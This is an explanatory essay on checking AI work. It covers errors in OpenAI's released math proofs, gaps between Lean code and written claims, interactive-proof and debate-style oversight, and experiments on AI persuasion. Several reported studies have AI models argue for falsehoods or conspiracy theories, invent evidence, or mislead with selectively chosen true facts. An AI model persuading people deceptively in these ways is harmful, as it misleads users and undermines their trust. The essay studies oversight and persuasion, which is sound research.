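OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Accounts differ on who caught the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI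 publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is 2.4%, but that isn't an error rate, because it leaves out any mistakes in manuscripts that nobody has read closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to turn out right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, Infobae reported in late November. He worries most about the proofs without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the model produced a confident but wrong proof.

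Closer checking of a few papers found many more mistakes. OSVerify is a tool in which one AI agent splits a proof into parts and proposes possible errors, and a second agent classes each as not real, minor or substantial. Shurui Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. Liu, a Stanford mathematician, works with the tool's developers. The preprints may not be typical, because they made unusually ambitious claims.

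Flawed proofs of correct conclusions are a problem for any method that rewards finding flaws. In recursive debate, a debater who loses one point loses the whole debate. A competent critic would have won against all eleven preprints, and training on those verdicts would have penalised answers that seem right. The judge needs to know whether the author can repair a flaw, which is often harder to decide than whether the flaw exists.

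Liu also gives figures on how well AI checking carries over from contest problems to research. The table shows the share of wrong proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the right ones. The research proofs are attempts at First Proof, a set of problems from mathematicians' own unpublished work.

| Method | Putnam contest proofs | First Proof research proofs |
|---|---|---|
| One AI judge | 0% | 0% |
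| Vote of 16 AI judgements | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 89.6% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that a single judge could meet the 5% limit only by accepting everything. Training the second agent added 19 points on contest proofs but only four on research proofs, which were not in its training data. Four points is two or three proofs out of 59, so the training may not have helped on research proofs at all. The researchers chose a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems that a model can't reliably handle. A current model would probably score higher throughout, so the difference between the columns is more informative than the scores.

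AI proofs may also differ from the human proofs that critics and probes learn from. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with mathlib, the main library of human-written Lean mathematics. The mix of steps in OpenAI's proofs was 5.8 times as far from mathlib's as random samples of mathlib were from the rest of it. Adjusting for automated steps reduced the ratio to between 3.4 and 3.9. Some of the remaining difference may come from subject matter, which the comparison didn't control for.

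### What a computer-checked proof leaves open

Lean can establish that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that it means the same as the sentence in the manuscript. For example, one manuscript in OpenAI's collection requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles). *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out that the Lean version omits this requirement, which OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. Omitting a requirement makes a theorem stronger if the requirement was an assumption, but weaker if it was a property of something the theorem constructs, so somebody has to read both versions to find out whether the omission matters.

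A similar mismatch affected a separate OpenAI result, the September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the proof's Lean code does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

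Two further papers indicate how common mismatches are. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translates whole research papers into Lean. All of its output passed Lean's check, but experts judged only 473 of 494 items faithful to the source, so about 4% passed despite meaning something else. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI audits also found errors in 11 of 50 formal statements that people had written and reviewed. In another seven cases, the audits found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

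The formal statement can also be accurate but weaker than the result announced to the public. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. After the release of the Lean code, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post by Peter Woit, argued that the code proves a weak form of existence that the official statement of the problem excludes. A computer can't settle that dispute, which is about what the problem requires.

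Formal checking therefore leaves people with a smaller task, though not always an easy one. The Lean code for the September Navier–Stokes proof runs to about 230,000 lines, too many for a person to referee. *LeanReviewBench* describes a tool that, for a project on Brownian motion, narrowed 227 linked items behind the main theorem to 14 whose meaning a person should check. Debate is meant to reduce work in a similar way, by turning a long argument into a short question. But even with Lean, the short question still needs a specialist, and most subjects have no equivalent of Lean to handle the rest.

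### Testing a method without an answer key

Researchers can check forecasts by waiting for the outcomes. If a method gets 80 of 100 unrelated yes-or-no forecasts right, its true accuracy probably lies between about 72% and 88%. But a test of one-year forecasts takes a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Questions whose outcomes are already known give faster results, but the model's training data may include those outcomes. Accuracy on forecasts that resolve soon is also a poor guide to accuracy on claims about the distant future.

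Another approach is to use questions whose answers experts know but have not published. First Proof did this in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians released ten problems from their current research. Experts judged about five of the solutions from an internal OpenAI model to be correct, according to Liu, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system. Marking could not be automatic even with the known solutions, because a new proof can be correct without resembling the known one. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The organisers then revealed their solutions, as Scientific American reported, so future models may have seen them. This approach also leaves out the most important questions, those that no expert has answered.

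Published corrections are an easier source of hidden answers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tests models on 83 papers containing 91 errors that led to a correction or retraction. The best model in that 2025 test, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one. Those scores are now old, but any test designed this way can include only errors that somebody noticed, so it may count a newly discovered error as a false alarm.

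Researchers can instead plant errors in correct work, so that they know exactly what there is to find, and count how many a method catches. Others have similarly planted secrets and false answers in models to test probes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, warns that inserted errors can be ones that would not arise in practice. Models also tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since either may involve only a couple of symbols. And the test can't include mistakes that nobody has thought of.

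Blind expert review asks specialists to judge a piece of work without knowing who produced it or what the method concluded. Even without full blinding, experts can judge whether a checker's complaints are justified. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), they confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes (83%) that an AI checker had flagged in published AI papers. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, and did not assess importance or novelty. Reviewing only what it flagged also can't show how many mistakes it missed.

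Experts can also judge work that has no answer key. But blinding them is difficult when the best judges have worked on the question themselves, because they can tell when an answer isn't their own. And if the experts share a misconception, they will approve work that repeats it and may reject work that corrects it.

### Questioning an AI until the evidence is strong enough

A person who can't follow a whole argument may still be able to test parts of it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) works out when passing such tests justifies accepting a claim. In complexity theory, an interactive proof is an exchange in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Here the prover is a single AI and the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

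In their main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no clashes. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once. The organiser then repeatedly draws one requirement at random and checks it against the original records. If there are *J* requirements and at least one fails, each draw has at least a 1/*J* chance of hitting the problem, whatever the AI says. A false claim therefore passes a correctly performed check with probability at most *q* = 1 − 1/*J*. If the organiser performs checks correctly with probability at least *c*, the limit becomes

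*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. The organiser accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that the actual chance never exceeds δ, even if the AI adapts its answers to the earlier questions.

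Freivalds' check, which tests whether two matrices (tables of numbers) were multiplied correctly, is a best case for the method. It multiplies both sides of the claimed result by a random list of zeros and ones and compares them. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so *q* is 0.5. If a person does the sums correctly 90% of the time, *q̄* is 0.55. With δ at 5%, the evidence has to reach 20. Five passes give 19.9, so the person needs six.

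Every added check also creates another chance of rejecting a true claim. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product of the chances, in every round, that the AI answers adequately and that the person checks correctly. If the AI always answers adequately and the person is right 90% of the time, the minimum after six checks is only 0.9⁶, or 53%. If the person is right 99% of the time, five checks are enough and the minimum rises to 95%.

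Random checks are much less useful when a single flaw could be anywhere. If a schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements, even a perfect checker would need 59 random checks to reach the same 5% limit, while checking the whole list would take only 20. An obfuscated argument with one false step among 100 would need 299 random checks. Random checking saves work only if each check has a good chance of exposing a false claim, as Freivalds' check does.

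The guarantees also depend on conditions that somebody has to establish separately for each task:

- the claim is definitely true or false, which excludes claims with no agreed test;
- the verifier knows a minimum chance that a false claim will fail the check, however the AI behaves;
- the verifier knows a minimum for how reliably the person performs each check;
- the person can complete enough checks before running out of time or attention.

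The second condition is the hardest to meet outside mathematics and record-keeping. The man with high blood pressure could ask the chatbot for a source, but nobody knows how often that would expose a false claim about a painkiller. He can ask questions based on his suspicions. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, these may help him decide what to check next, but they add no evidence unless a fixed share of the rounds uses a check with a known chance of catching a false claim.

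The paper's experiments used a second AI as the verifier, so they don't measure how reliably people check answers. On hard science and general-knowledge questions, answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### When two methods agree

If no method is reliable enough alone, people could accept a claim only when two methods agree on it. Suppose each is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. The methods therefore agree on 68% of questions and are right on 64/68, or 94%, of those. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every question and are right 80% of the time, so the second method adds nothing.

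Real pairs will fall between these extremes, and the rate of agreement shows where. Whenever two methods disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If their average accuracy is *p* and they agree on a share *A* of questions, it follows that

accuracy when they agree = [*p* − (1 − *A*)/2] / *A*

| How often two 80%-accurate methods agree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|
| 68% (independent errors) | 94% |
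| 80% | 88% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 80% |

A developer can measure how often two methods agree on questions that nobody can answer, but can measure their accuracy only on checkable questions, where the average can hide a group on which both usually fail. Suppose each method is right on 95% of ordinary questions and 35% of difficult ones, and a quarter of the questions are difficult. Each is 80% accurate overall, and when they agree they are right 87% of the time. But when they agree on a difficult question, they are right only 22% of the time, even if their errors within each group are independent. If hard-to-check claims resemble the difficult group, agreement makes a false answer look better supported.

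Liu describes a case in which agreement between AI reviewers was weak evidence that a proof was correct. Twelve rounds of checks, using two Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found no error in an early draft of a proof that Liu co-wrote about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory. OSVerify, running the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error that affected three places. If each round had independently had a 50% chance of catching the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been 1 in 4,096. More likely, the rounds tended to miss the same kinds of error, or this one was very hard for any of them to catch. Liu chose the example to show what OSVerify can do, so we can't infer from it how often AI reviewers all miss an error.

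Two methods work better together when they fail for different reasons. Lean will catch a wrong sign deep in a proof that a specialist could easily miss, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one the author meant to prove. The specialist may notice that mistake by reading the statement. A probe and a debate that use the same model, however, may both fail if that model has learned a common misconception. For the man with high blood pressure, a second chatbot trained on much the same text would add less than a pharmacist's database that lists known interactions between the two drugs.

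## From a correct answer to better-informed people

A correct answer helps the man with high blood pressure only if he believes it, and he may believe a wrong answer just as readily. Lukas Finnveden's essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) discusses how AI could improve what people believe. Forethought, the research organisation that published it, studies the arrival of advanced AI. "Epistemics" here means how a society finds things out and spreads what it has found.

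### Finnveden's argument

Finnveden groups together scalable oversight (which includes debate), weak-to-strong training and the search for latent knowledge, and gives two reasons why they could improve human knowledge.

At present, someone who reads a confident statement from an AI has little to go on except how it sounds. If debate, weak-to-strong training or interpretability worked, people could distrust bare assertions without missing true answers, because they could still accept statements that came with support. The support might be an argument broken into steps that somebody had spot-checked, a scientific understanding of how the model's training generalises, or a reading of what the model represents internally.

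His other reason is that the methods should help most where feedback is poor. An engineer can usually test a new device, so people will find out whether an AI is good at designing devices. They get much less feedback on long-range forecasts, policy or philosophy. Finnveden imagines an AI trained to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful ways of understanding the world, but its developers would see only its price predictions.

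The argument works only if support is harder to fake than confidence. It might not be when arguments are obfuscated or when probes track common belief. Poor feedback also makes the methods harder to validate, so the areas where Finnveden expects them to be most useful are the ones where people would have the least evidence that they work.

### Measuring asymmetric persuasion

Finnveden wants AI to be good at persuading people of true things relative to its ability to persuade them of anything. He calls this asymmetric persuasion. A model that became twice as convincing both when it was right and when it was wrong would not have improved in this respect.

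An experiment could measure this with two-choice questions whose answers specialists know. Each participant answers alone, then an AI argues for the other answer, and the participant answers again. This means the AI argues for the truth to people who began wrong and for a falsehood to people who began right. The experimenters measure the share of each group that switches, then subtract the share that switches among people who answer twice without hearing from an AI. Other participants are first warned that AI can mislead, or read a debate between two AIs instead. The figures in this table are invented.

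| Condition | Began wrong, switched to the truth | Began right, switched to a falsehood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 60% | 45% | 1.33 |
| Chat after a warning | 40% | 30% | 1.33 |
| Debate | 55% | 20% | 2.75 |

In this example, the warning makes people harder to persuade of anything, while debate mainly protects people who were already right. Finnveden's argument predicts a result like the last row. The experimenters should report the switching rates as well as the ratio, because rates of 4% and 1% would give a ratio of four even though almost nobody would be better informed. They should also train the AI to persuade people of falsehoods as thoroughly as they train it to persuade people of truths, withhold the correct answers until the end, and test people again months later.

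*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments close to this design. Participants answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser who had to defend an assigned answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion (feedback) and others didn't. Some received only a one-line hint naming an answer. The table shows how often the adviser persuaded a participant who had started with the other answer.

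| Adviser | Arguing for the truth | Arguing for a falsehood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hint, no feedback | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| AI conversation, no feedback | 81% | 48% | 1.7 |
| AI conversation, feedback | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |
| Human conversation, feedback | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |

The first two rows give Finnveden some support. Truth had a clear advantage when the AI had to argue for its answer, but none when it merely asserted one. However, arguing also made falsehoods more convincing. The advantage is also less certain than it looks, because Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison and could not detect an advantage in participants' first conversations (65% against 59%). In the last two rows, which come from a separate experiment, the advantage was clear for human advisers and borderline for the AI (p = .06), though the difference between the humans and the AI could be due to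 chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers struggled to defend false positions.

The result also depends on how much people know beforehand. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Participants working alone scored 70.2%. Those advised by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.4% on questions where it argued for the right answer and 55.1% where it argued for the wrong one. The truthful AI therefore removed about 41% of the errors people made alone, while the deceptive AI spoiled about 22% of their right answers. Deception still changed the average score more, by 15.1 points compared with 12.2, because people working alone had more right answers to lose than errors to correct. If both effects stayed the same size, an AI would have to argue for the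 truth more than about 55% of the time to leave quiz takers better informed.

### Persuasive and accurate are different things

Current AI systems are very good at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash bonuses.

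The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received further coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. People hardly noticed inaccuracies, as the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of just 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

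Making a model more persuasive can also make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 76,977 people, checked more than 466,000 claims by AI systems. The most persuasive strategy overall was telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, but this cut one GPT-4o version's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

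The errors probably didn't make the model more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model made to produce many claims may just get more of them wrong. If so, a developer could require accuracy without making the model worse at arguing for the truth.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American participants to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When told to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0.

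Part of the improvement came from the model failing to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In the rest, it still raised belief in the theory, largely by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Checking each statement separately won't catch this. A debate opponent might catch it by supplying the missing context, but Costello and colleagues didn't test that.

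They also compared four newer models whose instructions allowed them to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer's training choices can evidently change asymmetric persuasion a great deal, even without debate, weak-to-strong training or probes.

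The effects of the short conversations in these studies faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Beliefs about facts may last longer, but a test of whether people are better informed still has to include a later follow-up.

### What a member of the public could do with each method

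Of the three methods, debate gives the public the most to examine. The man with high blood pressure could read the case for and against the painkiller, check a quotation from the leaflet in his packet, and notice if one side had no answer to an objection. He would need time, and he might still choose badly, as many judges of debates about unfamiliar science did. He would also have to trust that whoever ran the debate used two equally capable debaters and showed him everything they wrote.

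Someone who uses a model improved through weak-to-strong training sees only its answer. To support that answer, they have to rely on other people's claims about how the model was trained and how it did on other questions.

He would also get a probe's reading second-hand. An expert might tell him that a probe of the model's activations gave "this combination is safe" a truth score of 0.9. To judge that report, he would need to know how the expert trained and tested the probe. He would also depend on the company that runs the model, since outsiders usually can't read the activations of a model whose weights are private.

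In the last two cases he relies on testimony, as he does whenever he takes a pharmacist's advice. But pharmacists have training, licences and a professional record, and he needs some equivalent for the AI.

However, an AI's good record can be a poor guide to whether its next answer is true. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI gave a group of 24 people correct advice four times, and they saw after each conversation that it had been right. It then argued for a false answer to a question they were unsure about, and 96% of them accepted it. The group was small, but a certificate earned on checkable questions might similarly lead people to accept a false answer to a question nobody can check.

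People didn't learn from the AI's record without feedback. In a later experiment, the AI tried to talk participants out of correct answers they felt sure of. After four rounds with feedback, an AI that had always been right succeeded 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong succeeded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even participants who had learned that an AI was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

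### Who would vouch for the AI

The developer knows most about a model but also sells it. Finnveden therefore proposes independent evaluators, who would publish reports on how truthful popular AI systems are. In the Forethought essay he suggests that they measure:

- the share of a model's statements that are clearly true, debatable or clearly false;
- the results of lie-detection tests;
- how often the model contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences;
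- whether it becomes evasive, or changes its tone or sources, on topics where its developer has an interest;
- whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after discussing related topics with it.

The last measure is the most useful for judging whether people end up better informed, because it can detect a model that misleads with true statements. Evaluators could also supply some of the feedback that individual users lack. But they would know the right answers to only some questions, which limits what they can honestly certify.

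People would have to trust the evaluators too. Finnveden would like several institutions with different political affiliations to check the same methods, or to train their own truth-seeking models and see whether the models agree. He also suggests a non-partisan government agency. Agreement between political opponents would be good evidence against deliberate bias, but not against a mistake all the models share.

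He also proposes demonstrating what AI advice can do, especially to governments and the leading AI companies. He expects them to have the best access to powerful systems, and he particularly wants their decisions to be well informed. An early demonstration, such as accurate forecasting, might persuade them to invest in better methods. He isn't sure this would work, because officials may care more about their general impression of a model than about its forecasting scores. He tentatively favours developing the tools outside government first, because he thinks governments would be harder to work with.

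A successful forecasting demonstration would show that the AI can be right, but officials also need to recognise when it is misleading them. Finnveden suggests testing this by having a team make the AI's advice as subtly misleading as possible, then seeing whether the people it advises notice.

By the time he wrote, the forecasting website Metaculus was running a series for bots only, and the funder Open Philanthropy was paying the company FutureSearch to develop tests of AI forecasting. These projects measure the AI's accuracy, not whether its users learn anything.

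The persuasion studies of 2025 and 2026 come closer to what Finnveden wants from evaluators. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, co-wrote both papers led by Hackenburg, which compare the accuracy of different models. Costello and colleagues reported that when models were told to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 made false claims 3.6% of the time, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The models had permission to invent evidence, so these figures don't measure how often their ordinary answers are false.

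All of these experiments used recruited participants, and none gave people a debate, a certified model or a probe reading to use in their own decisions. The closest to everyday life was a fundraising test in which Hackenburg and colleagues let people give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI raised about 21 pence more per person, and professional canvassers about 7 pence more. The test measured how much people gave, but not whether donors understood the charity's work any better.

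### Help for liars, unwelcome answers and too much reliance

Training an AI to win debates also trains it to persuade, and somebody could use that AI without an opponent to challenge it. This is a serious worry because persuasive models are cheap to make. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o by having a second model pick the most convincing of at least 12 possible replies.

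The best reply is that liars already have such tools, while people who want to check a claim have few. Probes don't produce arguments, and in a debate an opponent can challenge each lie. Corrections can also work well. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants believed the conspiracy theory less after a second conversation, in which the AI rebutted its own false claims, than they had at the start. The reply is weaker for private conversations, where there is no opponent and nobody returns with a correction.

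People may also prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one. In that experiment, participants rated the AI that promoted their conspiracy theory as more informative and less adversarial than the AI that argued against it, and trust in AI rose more among those who talked to the one that promoted it. A company that competes for users' approval could respond by making its AI more agreeable and less accurate.

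Finnveden thinks people often choose the truth when the choice is clear enough. He adds that they may support a reliable method before they know its results, because they expect it to confirm what they already believe. Some evidence suggests that people care about accuracy, at least in public. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory made people much less willing to share posts supporting it, while arguments for it had little effect on sharing. But these participants were unsure at the start, so committed believers might react differently.

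The last worry is that people who can get reliable answers will stop practising their own judgement. Finnveden himself expects that delegating more thinking to AI could weaken people's incentives to hold reasonable beliefs. Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade than other people. This is mildly reassuring, but they may also differ from other people in other ways.

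The best answer to the worry about relying on AI is that most people learn most of what they know from others, which does little harm if they can tell when to stop relying on them. Debate has an advantage because it shows readers reasons they might use again. Weak-to-strong training and interpretability give them a verdict but leave them no better at judging the next one. Researchers could test this by asking people a new question on the same subject weeks later, without the AI's help.
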